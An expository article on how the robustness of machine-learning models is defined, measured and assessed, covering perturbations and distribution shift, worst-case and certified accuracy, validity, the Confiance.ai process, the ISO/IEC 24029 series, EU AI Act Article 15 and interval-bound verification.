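# Assessing the Robustness of Machine-Learning Models: Methods, Frameworks and Validity

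## What it means to call a model robust

Robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or working conditions change. These models are programs that have learned from examples to do tasks such as labelling photographs, transcribing speech, estimating a patient's risk or answering questions. Developers test their models before release, but a model can get a perfect score and still fail on inputs that differ only slightly from those in the test.

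Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading vision-language models of early 2025, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. When shown familiar subjects such as animals, logos, national flags and chessboards, every model identified every subject and counted its parts correctly. The researchers then changed a detail in each picture, such as adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and still asked plain questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Accuracy averaged 17.05% across the study's seven kinds of picture and was 2.50% on the five-legged mammals. About three in four answers matched the familiar version of the subject, such as four legs for the dog or three stripes for the logo. These models are now old, and newer ones may count better. But the ordinary pictures could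 not have exposed the fault, because a model that counts legs and a model that repeats the usual number for dogs give the same answer on an ordinary dog.

Standard testing hides such faults because of how it is set up. A developer splits a collection of examples into *training data*, from which the model learns, and *test data*, which are held back to check what it learned. As Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Learning Testing*, the test data stand in for future data. Both sets come from one *distribution*, meaning the pattern of which inputs occur and how often, and five-legged dogs hardly occur at all in the distribution of animal photographs.

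Later inputs can depart from that pattern through perturbation or distribution shift. A *perturbation* is a change to an input, whether accidental or made by a tester or an attacker. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it meets later, and it can happen without anyone altering an input. A draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser intended for an even mix of male and female speakers but used by a group that is 80% men. Suppose (the figures are invented) that it transcribes 90% of the men's sentences correctly and 96% of the women's. Its accuracy is then 93% on the even mix but 91.2% in use, because more of the speakers are men.

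### The four parts of a robustness claim

"The model is robust" is an unfinished sentence, much as "the bridge is strong enough" is unfinished until somebody names the load. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, both build on a definition by Freiesleben and Grote that finishes it with four parts. The *target* is whatever has to stay stable, usually some measure of performance. The *modifier* is the thing that changes, such as the input images or the mix of patients. The *domain* is the range of changes that the claim covers, and the *tolerance* is the largest movement in the target that still counts as robust. Write $T$ for the target under ordinary conditions, $T_m$ for the target after the modifier takes the value $m$, $D$ for the domain, $\alpha$ for the tolerance and $d$ for a measure of distance.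 The target is then robust to the modifier if

$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D.$$

A claim of robustness covers every change in the domain, so a single change that moves the target too far refutes it, however unusual that change is. The change does not have to occur, because the claim concerns what the target would do if it did.

Each part requires a decision, and the target is the one people most often get wrong. In an example from Tamponi and colleagues, a video filter for children needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through must be harmless, even if it blocks some acceptable videos. A shoplifting detector may instead need high recall, the share of actual shoplifters it flags. Since shoplifters are rare, dim lighting could make the detector miss most of them while barely changing its overall accuracy, and a robustness test based on accuracy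 would still pass it.

Maintaining performance is also different from keeping output the same. In the five-legged dog case, the right answer changes with the picture, and the models failed because their answers changed too little. More often in robustness research, the right answer stays the same, and a robust model would keep its answer. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes such a test of five image-recognition networks. Four named all 51 objects in upright poses and the fifth missed one, but people with unlimited viewing time clearly beat the networks on unusual poses. The ISO draft uses a separate term, stability, for output that does not vary under specified perturbations.

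The tolerance depends on how serious a mistake would be. Ben Braiek and Khomh contrast a model that supports clinical decisions, where little loss of performance is acceptable, with a spam filter. They require that performance not fall below a permitted level, whereas Freiesleben and Grote limit the size of the drop. A model that slips from 70% to 65% accuracy is within a tolerance of five points but below a minimum of 80%.

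Most standards documents repeat a different definition. In a technical report on neural networks, ISO (2021) defines a robust AI system, in effect, as one that can go on performing equally well "under any circumstances". *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls this definition widely accepted and traces it to a draft of ISO's vocabulary standard for AI. Measured against the four parts, the definition has a loose target, because it doesn't specify which performance must be maintained. Its domain contains everything, and it gives no tolerance, which read literally means a tolerance of zero.

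No one can test whether a model works under all circumstances. Read literally, that standard rules out every image classifier, because none can identify an object when the camera's lens cap is on. Excluding such cases means specifying which circumstances count. Until they are listed, a tester doesn't know which images to collect or when to stop, and no finite number of passed tests can establish a claim about all conditions. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), a method for arguing that autonomous systems are safe, likewise requires developers to first define both the circumstances and the level of robustness that suffices.

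ISO has reasons to keep a vocabulary entry broad. The 2021 report notes that the definition should leave room for hardware failure and other circumstances besides changed input data. The 2025 draft repeats the phrase as a general goal, then requires organisations to document the domain of use, the perturbations and the thresholds. The wording therefore covers a family of properties, and an assessor still has to choose one. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call the chosen version a *robustness claim*. One such claim is that accuracy on daylight photographs of road signs falls by no more than three percentage points when a tester adds random noise of a stated strength. That claim does not cover fog. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another.

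### Accuracy, generalisation and uncertainty

A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly stable. If half the test pictures show cats, it scores 50% whether or not the pictures are noisy, upside down or darkened. Stability therefore does not measure quality, and a robustness figure means little without the *nominal performance*, which is the performance on unchanged test data from the intended conditions of use.

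Generalisation, in its strict sense, is good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Ben Braiek and Khomh treat generalisation as necessary for robustness but not sufficient. It is clearly not sufficient, since the five vision-language models did flawlessly on ordinary pictures and still were not robust. The claim that it is necessary needs qualifying, because the all-cats classifier satisfies the four-part definition without having learned anything. It is better to say that a robustness claim is worth making only if the model generalises. Researchers also speak of out-of-distribution generalisation, which sounds like robustness. Ben Braiek and Khomh object that the phrase doesn't specify which other distributions count or how much loss is acceptable, and a robustness claim must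 specify both.

Uncertainty quantification estimates how far each prediction can be trusted. Some uncertainty comes from randomness in the data that no model could remove (aleatoric uncertainty), and some from the limits of the model and its training data (epistemic uncertainty). A system can use these estimates to pass doubtful cases to a person. But the estimate is itself an output, so a perturbation can distort it and leave the model confident in a wrong answer. Low entropy, which means that the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, therefore seems a doubtful sign of robustness, although ISO's 2025 draft suggests using it as one. A model that gave the same answer with 99% confidence for every picture would score well on that measure.

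### Accidents and attacks

*Adversarial robustness* concerns changes that someone makes to mislead the model. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of noise that is invisible to the human eye but makes a medical model label moles as malignant tumours. The changes can also be visible and physical, such as sunglasses in a test of face detection. *Non-adversarial robustness*, which Tamponi and colleagues call natural robustness, concerns changes that arise without intent, such as snow on a traffic sign, a different make of scanner, or an ageing patient population.

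An image alone may not show whether a change is natural or adversarial. A white patch on a stop sign, for example, could be snow or an attacker's sticker. Snow lands anywhere, so if the model misreads the sign for only one patch position in ten thousand, snow will rarely cause an error. An attacker, however, can try positions until one works. An assessor of adversarial robustness therefore has to state a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can change.

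Which kind of robustness matters depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues, following Freiesleben and Grote, observe that protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. The kind of robustness does not determine how strict a test should be, though. If a rare combination of low sun and wet road can kill somebody, an assessor may want to know the model's worst performance across weather conditions, even though no attacker is involved.

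### Three measures and their formulas

Let $h(x)$ be the model's answer to an input $x$, and $y$ the correct answer. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary test data. The model's nominal accuracy is the probability that it answers correctly on a case from $P$:

$$A_P = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,h(x) = y\,].$$

The *performance drop* compares this with accuracy under changed conditions, which have their own distribution $Q$:

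$$\Delta = A_P - A_Q.$$

Zhang and colleagues define robustness as this kind of difference, and allow the perturbation to affect any component of the system, including the training data and the learning program. The drop is simple to compute but can be misread. A model that falls from 95% to 85% drops ten points, twice as much as one that falls from 70% to 65%, yet it is more accurate in both conditions. Ben Braiek and Khomh also give a score that divides the two accuracies instead of subtracting them, but it ranks these two models in the same misleading order (0.89 against 0.93).

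*Worst-case accuracy* needs a *perturbation set*, the collection of all changed versions of an input that the claim covers. The usual recipe takes every input within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) of the original:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{\,x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which combines many small differences into one distance. Suppose a tester takes a greyscale image, whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), brightens one pixel by 3 levels and darkens another by 4. The 0-norm counts the changed pixels, giving 2. The 2-norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. The infinity-norm is the largest single change, which is 4. With $\varepsilon$ = 4, the altered image lies inside the set under the infinity-norm but outside it under the 2-norm, so a radius is meaningful only if the assessor names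 the norm. None of the three norms measures how different two images look to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance but no visible difference.

Worst-case accuracy is then the share of cases that the model gets right under every change in the set:

$$A_{\text{wc}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,h(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)\,].$$

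Robust accuracy can never exceed nominal accuracy, because each unchanged input belongs to its own perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues' definition of local robustness is weaker. It requires only that $h(x') = h(x)$, so a model that gives the same wrong answer across the whole set still passes. Checking every member of the set is infeasible. For a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels and an infinity-norm radius of 4 levels, each pixel can take up to nine values, so the set can contain up to $9^{10{,}000}$ images.

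The *probability of failure* replaces "every" with "how often". It requires a distribution $R$ over perturbations $\delta$, for instance random noise of a certain strength:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P,\ \delta\sim R}\,[\,h(x+\delta) \ne y\,].$$

Over a whole test set, the failure probability is one minus the accuracy under noise. It is useful separately from accuracy when an assessor wants to know how rarely the model fails on a single input, or when failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary accuracy table. Under the ISO draft, the assessor sets a critical probability beforehand and accepts the model if the estimate is lower. The result then depends on $R$. An input on which the model fails once in a million draws has a very low failure probability but still counts as a failure in worst-case accuracy.

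### A thousand images, four results

An invented test shows how far apart these quantities can lie. A tester has 1,000 images and a perturbation set with a fixed radius.

- The model classifies 950 of the images correctly as they stand.
- With random noise from the permitted set, it classifies 900 correctly.
- Against the strongest attack that the tester could find, a program that searches for the most damaging permitted change, it classifies 620 correctly.
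- For 480 images, a different program proves that no permitted change can lead to a wrong answer.

What is the worst-case accuracy? For 380 images the tester now holds a permitted input that the model gets wrong. (For 50 of them it is the unchanged image.) No later result can rescue those 380, so at most 620 images are correct under every permitted change. The proofs cover 480 images, so at least that many are. Hence

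$$\frac{480}{1000} \le A_{\text{wc}} \le \frac{620}{1000},$$

or between 48% and 62%. The lower figure is the *certified accuracy*. The 140 images in between are the ones for which the attack found nothing and the proof did not go through. Each of them either has a harmful permitted change or has none, and nobody knows which. A stronger attack could pull the upper bound down and a sharper proof method could push the lower bound up.

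The noise result gives an upper bound of 90%, because 100 images failed under a permitted change, but the attack has already given a tighter one. The noise result gives no lower bound, because random draws can miss rare errors. If one noise draw in 100,000 leads to a wrong answer for some image, a single draw will almost certainly miss it, and even a thousand draws have only about a 1% chance of finding it. An attack program instead uses the model's responses to guide its search for an error. The figure of 900 is still useful for measuring the performance drop under this noise, which is five points, and the estimated probability of failure, which is 10%.

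For these images, bounds of 48% and 62% establish a claim of at least 45% worst-case accuracy and refute a claim of at least 65%. They leave a claim of at least 55% unresolved, but a tester who reported only the attack result would wrongly seem to have confirmed it. If the 1,000 images are a random sample from a larger population, each bound also has a sampling error of about three percentage points when applied to that population.

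### Construct validity and external validity

That sampling error describes only how much the result might vary on other images of the same kind. It doesn't account for two larger doubts, which test designers in many fields call questions of validity.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Before Vo and colleagues, several benchmarks had tested whether vision-language models rely on memory over the picture, but they used leading questions. For example, a tester would show a cat smaller than a mouse and ask, "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" A model that says yes may have ignored the picture or followed the wording of the question. Vo and colleagues therefore asked neutral questions and first checked that the models knew the ordinary subject. They also recorded which wrong answers the models gave. If the models were simply bad at counting,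 their errors should have been scattered, but they clustered on the familiar number. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points when the researchers removed the backgrounds, which is further evidence that familiar surroundings prompt the memorised answer. Poor counting may still explain some of the failures, but this test measures reliance on memory much better than leading questions can.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other data, places, times and users. For example, a speech recogniser for the German of Germany might lose only two points of accuracy when a tester adds background chatter. Even if the test measures robustness to chatter perfectly, it gives little reason to expect the same two-point loss in Vienna, because Austrian German differs in words and pronunciation. The ISO draft uses Austrian German as an example of input from outside such a system's intended domain.

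A robustness test needs both, because neither makes up for the lack of the other. Photographs of five-legged dogs almost never reach a deployed model, so the 2.50% in Vo and colleagues' test does not estimate how often users get a wrong leg count, even if the researchers isolated the cause carefully. A tester could also ask a model the cat-and-mouse question with thousands of new pictures, in ten countries, and get the same score each time. That result would generalize, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the picture or the wording had misled the model. More test images would reduce the sampling error in both cases without fixing either problem.

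## What the published assessment frameworks prescribe

Published frameworks offer procedures for testing a robustness claim, but they differ greatly in how many of the hard choices they leave to the assessor. The most concrete is a process for engineers from a French research programme. The international standards bodies have a three-part series on neural networks. The European Union imposes a legal duty of robustness, but the standard meant to support it is unfinished.

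### The Confiance.ai process

The Confiance.ai programme brought French companies and academic partners together to develop methods for building machine-learning systems where errors can be fatal, such as autonomous vehicles. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes the programme's process for testing robustness. They object that most existing methods assume the user is a specialist in machine-learning algorithms. The programme therefore designed its process for systems engineers and data engineers as well.

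Before any test, somebody has to state the requirement as the largest permitted change in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation. The engineer then works through four steps:

1. Collect the facts that determine the test: the task (say, image classification), the type of data and the type of perturbation, such as a change in brightness.
2. Choose a tool from the Confiance.ai set that can handle them.
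3. Apply the perturbation to the test set, run the model and record its performance on measures chosen beforehand.
4. Compare the result with the model's nominal behaviour.

If the difference is within the tolerance, the engineer reports that the model satisfies the requirement. If it is slightly over, the engineer can lower the perturbation intensity and test again until the difference is within the tolerance, or keep lowering the intensity to almost zero, regardless of the tolerance, to see how the model behaves across the whole range. If the difference is far over, the engineer stops and reports the result, because further tests aren't worth the effort. Awadid and Robert don't define the boundary between "slightly" and "far" over.

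Suppose a model that inspects photographs of welds classifies 95% of ordinary test images correctly (the figures are invented). The requirement allows accuracy to drop by three percentage points when the images are darkened by 40%. At that level, accuracy drops five points to 90%, so the model fails. The engineer considers the two-point excess slight, lowers the darkening to 30% and gets 92%. The process accepts this result because the drop is now exactly three points.

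The engineer now knows that the model tolerates 30% darkening. If accuracy falls steadily as the images get darker, the model's limit lies between 30% and 40%. This helps when comparing models or planning more training. But the requirement was set at 40%, where the model still loses five points. If the 40% figure came from measurements in the factory on winter afternoons, the model will still face that level of darkening in use. Awadid and Robert reserve the word "satisfied" for a model that passes at the original level, but they don't spell out what an engineer should report after a pass at a lower one. An accurate report would give both results, stating that the model fails at 40% and passes at 30%.

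The engineer could then improve the model, install lamps, or ask whoever set the requirement to accept 30% and restrict the system's use to match. Someone has to make and defend any such decision, rather than just turn down a setting in the test tool.

Even the pass at 30% is less certain than it looks. Suppose the test set has 1,000 images, and after darkening the model gets 40 wrong that it previously got right, and 10 right that it previously got wrong. Accuracy falls by a net 30 images, or three percentage points, but a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.6 to 4.4 points. Another thousand photographs from the same factory could easily put the model over the limit. The published steps compare the two results without allowing for sampling error.

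Several of the tools imitate problems that affect real cameras and sensors. One of them, AIMOS, adds noise to represent electrical interference, motion blur for a vibrating camera, and missing pixels or lines for a failing sensor. Naming these physical causes is useful because an engineer can then check whether they occur in the factory. Another tool runs adversarial attacks from an open-source IBM library, and two others can add noise to time series (measurements recorded over time). One component instead tests whether an attacker can remove or forge a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies a model's owner.

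Industrial partners tried the process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in factories. Awadid and Robert cannot publish the detailed results for confidentiality reasons, but they report that the partners' feedback led to improvements in AIMOS. Outsiders therefore know that engineers can carry out the process, but not how many models failed or whether the failures mattered.

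### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the 24029 series on neural networks, which are models built from many simple connected units whose connections adjust during training. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report, so it gives background and imposes no requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European edition of the same text.

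Part 1 sets out a workflow in which the assessor states the goals, plans the tests, runs them, analyses the outcomes, interprets them and decides whether the model meets the goals. If it doesn't, the assessor returns to an earlier step and may add goals or change the metrics. This flexibility is sensible while people are still learning what to measure, but it also lets a developer whose model fails on one metric look for an easier one, unless the first result stays on record.

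ISO/IEC warns against vague goals, but its "well-defined" example is also vague. The example requires the network to be robust to real or hypothetical inputs that are unlike its training data but from the same domain, as measured by metrics from a list. It sets no tolerance and doesn't specify which changes count, so a road-sign classifier could pass or fail depending on who picked the photographs.

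The report sorts methods into three classes. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets and give figures that another team can reproduce. Formal methods prove mathematical properties. Empirical methods, such as field trials, depend partly on expert judgement, so a second team may reach a different result. ISO/IEC expects assessors to combine methods because each covers only part of robustness. It acknowledges that test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance. For statistical assessments, it also calls for a suitable statistical test before the decision, a step missing from the weld example.

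Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a full international standard on formal methods. The assessor describes the network as a mathematical function, then writes the requirement as a mathematical statement. For a photograph that the network labels "car", the statement might be that no change to any single pixel alters the label. A program then tries to prove or disprove the statement and returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. ISO/IEC acknowledges that such methods can scale poorly. A proof also covers only the statement as written, which in this example is limited to single-pixel changes to one photograph.

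Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, announced a final ballot that would close on 27 April 2026. In September, the EU standards initiative StandICT.eu still listed it as a draft in its catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 AI — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The details below come from the December 2025 text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), and may change before publication.

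### What the draft of Part 3 asks for

An assessor can compile a list of perturbations top-down or bottom-up. The top-down approach starts by dividing the intended domain into parts. For an autonomous vehicle, the assessor might divide the environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, and derive perturbations from each. The bottom-up approach starts from failures in real data and groups them into categories that nobody had foreseen. ISO/IEC recommends the top-down approach at the start of a project, when no field data exist. A team working this way can only list the perturbations it thinks of, but it cannot work bottom-up until something has gone wrong.

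The draft also separates in-domain from out-of-domain robustness. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions within the intended use. For the German speech recogniser of the previous section, these include a cheap microphone and technical terms borrowed from English. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs outside the intended use, such as Austrian German, or familiar inputs in different proportions. Users can learn from an out-of-domain test what to expect if they go beyond the intended use, but the test doesn't extend that use. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because the draft counts a changed mix of male and female speakers as out-of-domain yet discusses distribution shift under in-domain assessment. An assessor would do better to describe the change itself than to rely on the label.

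ISO/IEC then gives five families of measures.

| Family | What the assessor measures | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of performance between expected and changed conditions | A maximum drop |
| Targeted response tests | Share of test cases in which the model reacts wrongly to a known change | A maximum failure rate |
| Separability metrics | Estimated size of the smallest change that alters a decision | Comparison with other models only |
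| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the model violates a robustness property | A maximum probability |
| Curvature analysis | How simple or sharply curved the model's outputs are | Comparison with other models only |

In a targeted test of a text model, a tester might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to the end of a social-media post, and check whether the model's answer changes. For a model that judges whether a review is favourable, the tester can add a positive phrase and check that the model's confidence in "favourable" does not fall by more than a set amount. These tests take less work because nobody has to label the correct answers, but a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change still passes.

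Reliability engineering estimates the probability of failure with methods that search for rare events instead of waiting for them to turn up.

ISO/IEC tells assessors to use separability metrics and curvature analysis only to compare models, not as assessments in their own right. A separability metric estimates how steeply a model's output responds to changes in the input, so if the samples miss the steepest place, the model is more fragile than the estimate suggests. Curvature analysis rests on an argument that simpler outputs go with greater robustness. One of five road-sign classifiers will have the lowest curvature even if all five misread signs in the rain, so ranking first doesn't show that a model is robust.

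For the other three families, the assessor must fix the threshold before the assessment and justify it from the task, the context of use and existing good practice. The draft gives no numbers. It also allows a team that sets no threshold at the start to set one during development, after measuring the model's baseline performance. Some projects need a baseline to know what is feasible. But a developer who has already seen how much accuracy the model loses in dim light can set the limit just above that loss and still meet the requirement to fix the threshold before the assessment.

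The draft distinguishes three types of dataset:

- A common dataset represents the domain, and the tester alters it by program. For example, the tester takes daylight photographs of road signs and darkens them.
- Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs that differ only in the condition under test, such as the same sign photographed from the same spot at noon and at dusk.
- Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate collections, one for normal conditions and one for abnormal. They can come from different sources and differ in size.

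Pairs make the cause of an error easier to identify, because separate collections can differ in more than the condition under test. If the dry-road photographs come from a city and the wet-road ones from the countryside, a loss of accuracy could come from rain, unfamiliar signs or both. ISO/IEC therefore requires that the condition under test be the main difference between the two collections. Separate collections have the advantage that they can show real rain, which can look quite different from a program's imitation.

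The draft presents low variation in cross-validation scores as a possible sign of robustness. In cross-validation, a developer repeatedly trains a model on most of the data and tests it on the part left out. The suggestion deserves suspicion because all the parts come from one collection, so scores on dry-road photographs can agree closely even if no one has tested the model in rain. The draft does describe cross-validation as giving only a rough estimate of how well performance holds up.

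The draft calls for testing each perturbation separately where possible, then testing meaningful combinations, since a model may cope with low light and with blur but not with both together. If engineers move the model to hardware with lower numerical precision, they should check that it still meets its thresholds. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and check the model against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

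### Article 15 and its unfinished standard

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes robustness a legal duty for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. As Tamponi and colleagues summarise it, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after release, it must also limit feedback loops, in which its own biased outputs distort what it learns next.

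Article 15 names no metric, perturbation or threshold, and it doesn't define "appropriate". It leaves benchmarks and measurement methods for the European Commission to work on with others. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the technical detail. The incentive to follow them, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, is a presumption of conformity. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, the authorities have to show that a system complying with it breaks the law.

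The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The December 2027 date is for uses that the Act lists, such as those in education, employment and law enforcement, and the August 2028 date is for AI inside products that already need outside safety checks.

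In February 2026, ETUC described prEN 18229-2, the draft standard for Article 15, as covering accuracy and robustness, and expected the drafting group to submit it to the Commission before a public enquiry. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still has accuracy and robustness in the title of Part 2 and dates the draft edition to January 2027. But the page's abstract describes a document about transparency, and StandICT.eu lists Part 2 as "Transparency". According to DIN, the committee began a separate Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness on 4 August 2026. The most likely explanation is that the drafters have split the old Part 2 and that Europe's robustness standard will now be prEN 18229-5.

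The first deadline falls sixteen months after the start of Part 5, which may be too little time, judging by the record so far. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the entry for Part 1 on logging, gives 12 February 2025 as the due date for its public enquiry, which began more than fifteen months late, on 28 May 2026. The new part may go faster if the drafters reuse text from the old Part 2, which had already been through a round of comments. A failed vote would not necessarily stop it either. ETUC reported that the draft standard on quality management failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists the standard as published.

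Without the standard, providers have to translate Article 15 into tests themselves. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists checks for each of the Act's requirements. Those for robustness and safety include stress testing, detection of changes in the data, fault injection and red teaming, in which people try to break the system. The list also includes backup components and a way to hand control to a human. These checks cover more kinds of failure than a perturbation test does, but several of them establish only whether a measure exists or has been carried out. For example, a provider can confirm that it monitors changes in its data without showing that the model stays accurate when they occur.

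The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Buscemi and colleagues describe it as high-level guidance that doesn't match the EU's specific legal duties. It can help an organisation manage its risks systematically, but it doesn't specify, for example, how much accuracy a model may lose in fog.

### General standards or standards for each use

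In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) favours mainly general robustness rules that apply across sectors, with additions for particular sectors or types of system where necessary. The JRC reasons that no standard can list every technique or prescribe how to measure robustness for every system, but a standard can govern how providers choose their measures and the conditions under which they test. General rules would also apply immediately to new kinds of product that have no sector standard.

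Tamponi and colleagues reply that the centre wants standards to be both general and clear enough to follow in a particular case, which they consider hardly feasible. They grant that general standards are more efficient to write and maintain, but they worry that a provider left to interpret broad rules will make arbitrary choices and comply only superficially.

Their main illustration compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the first, researchers subjected a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides to six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis using chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams compared the same measure of performance before and after the change, but the assessments otherwise had almost nothing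 in common.

The comparison shows how widely assessments can differ, but it is weaker evidence that the two uses need different tests, because the researchers may have been interested in different questions. Tissue slides also vary between laboratories, and the kidney study used training and test data from different sources. Someone could also attack a chest X-ray model. A general rule might serve both uses, requiring assessors to list the changes that could plausibly occur in use, justify the list and test every item on it.

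That rule works less well when a provider does not want to find faults. The maker of the X-ray model could list noise, blur and poor contrast, pass all three tests and never try images from another hospital. A standard for medical imaging could prevent this with one sentence requiring test data from a hospital that supplied no training data. Tamponi and colleagues have the stronger argument on such minimum tests. The Part 3 draft also supports their argument, because it requires thresholds but lets each provider choose its own.

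A detailed standard for every use is harder to defend, because each would need experts, a committee and regular revision, and the European committee is already behind with the general standards. Tamponi and colleagues would keep a general layer of principles and terms above standards for particular domains, each with a list of relevant perturbations. A repository of recommended tests would accompany the standards, and providers could propose additions as methods change. These additions would be only informative until the standards bodies adopted them. The Joint Research Centre also allows sector rules, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many there should be and how much choice to leave to the provider.

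### Whether passing predicts performance in use

Evidence that models which do well under a framework also do well after release would strengthen the case for any of these frameworks. Awadid and Robert report no such comparison, and the Part 3 draft contains none. Buscemi and colleagues apply their checks to one automotive system, which can show that the checks are usable but not that they predict performance after release. So far, the case for the frameworks rests on their steps being sensible, because a threshold is harder to adjust to suit the results if it is fixed beforehand, and a perturbation is easier to check when it is named.

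Better evidence is difficult to collect when the framework itself decides which models go into use. If a factory installs only the weld-inspection models that pass, nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have done worse. One remedy is to run a rejected model alongside the existing inspection, recording its answers without acting on them. Another is to compare the models that passed, since some will have passed by a wider margin than others.

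The monitoring duty in the Part 3 draft could supply much of the data. Suppose a weld-inspection model loses two percentage points of accuracy on artificially darkened images before release. During its first winter in use, human inspectors check a random sample of the welds it photographed in poor light and find that its accuracy is seven points lower than in good light. The test underestimated the loss, and the factory can use the photographs to find out why. Repeating the comparison across several factories and models would begin to show whether the darkening test predicts how much accuracy models lose in real poor light. The comparison requires people to establish the right answer for a sample of real cases, which is feasible for welds but can take years for a medical prognosis.

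## Mathematical proof that small input changes cannot alter an output

Testing a model on a thousand darkened photographs checks only a sample of the changes that a robustness claim covers. Formal verification, the subject of ISO/IEC 24029-2, aims to check all of them by proof. A program called a *verifier* takes a network, one input and a perturbation set, and tries to prove that the network answers correctly for every input in that set.

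A classifier usually gives every class a score and answers with the highest. Let $f_i(x')$ be the score of class $i$ for an input $x'$, and let $y$ be the correct class. In the formulation that Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) use in *SoundnessBench*, the verifier has to show that

$$f_y(x') - f_i(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) \text{ and every } i \ne y.$$

A single input that breaks the inequality is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network, but a proof is much harder to check.

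*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier *sound* if the statement being checked holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and *complete* if the verifier returns "true" whenever the statement holds. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, and an attack program that returns "true" whenever it finds no error is complete. Soundness matters more to an assessor because people may rely on a false proof, whereas an "unknown" result only widens the gap between the lower and upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

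### Interval bounds on a small network

The simplest sound method sends ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2.$$

ReLU is a common building block that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network answers "yes" if the score $s$ is positive. At the point (0.6, 0.3), the hidden units are 0.9 and 0.3, so the score is 0.6. The table shows how the ranges carry through the network when each input can increase or decrease.

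| Quantity | Each input moves by up to 0.1 | Each input moves by up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |
| $h_1$ | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Score | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.3 |

With movements of up to 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.2, so the answer is "yes" at all of the infinitely many points in the set. With movements of up to 0.2, the range includes negative scores, so the method is inconclusive.

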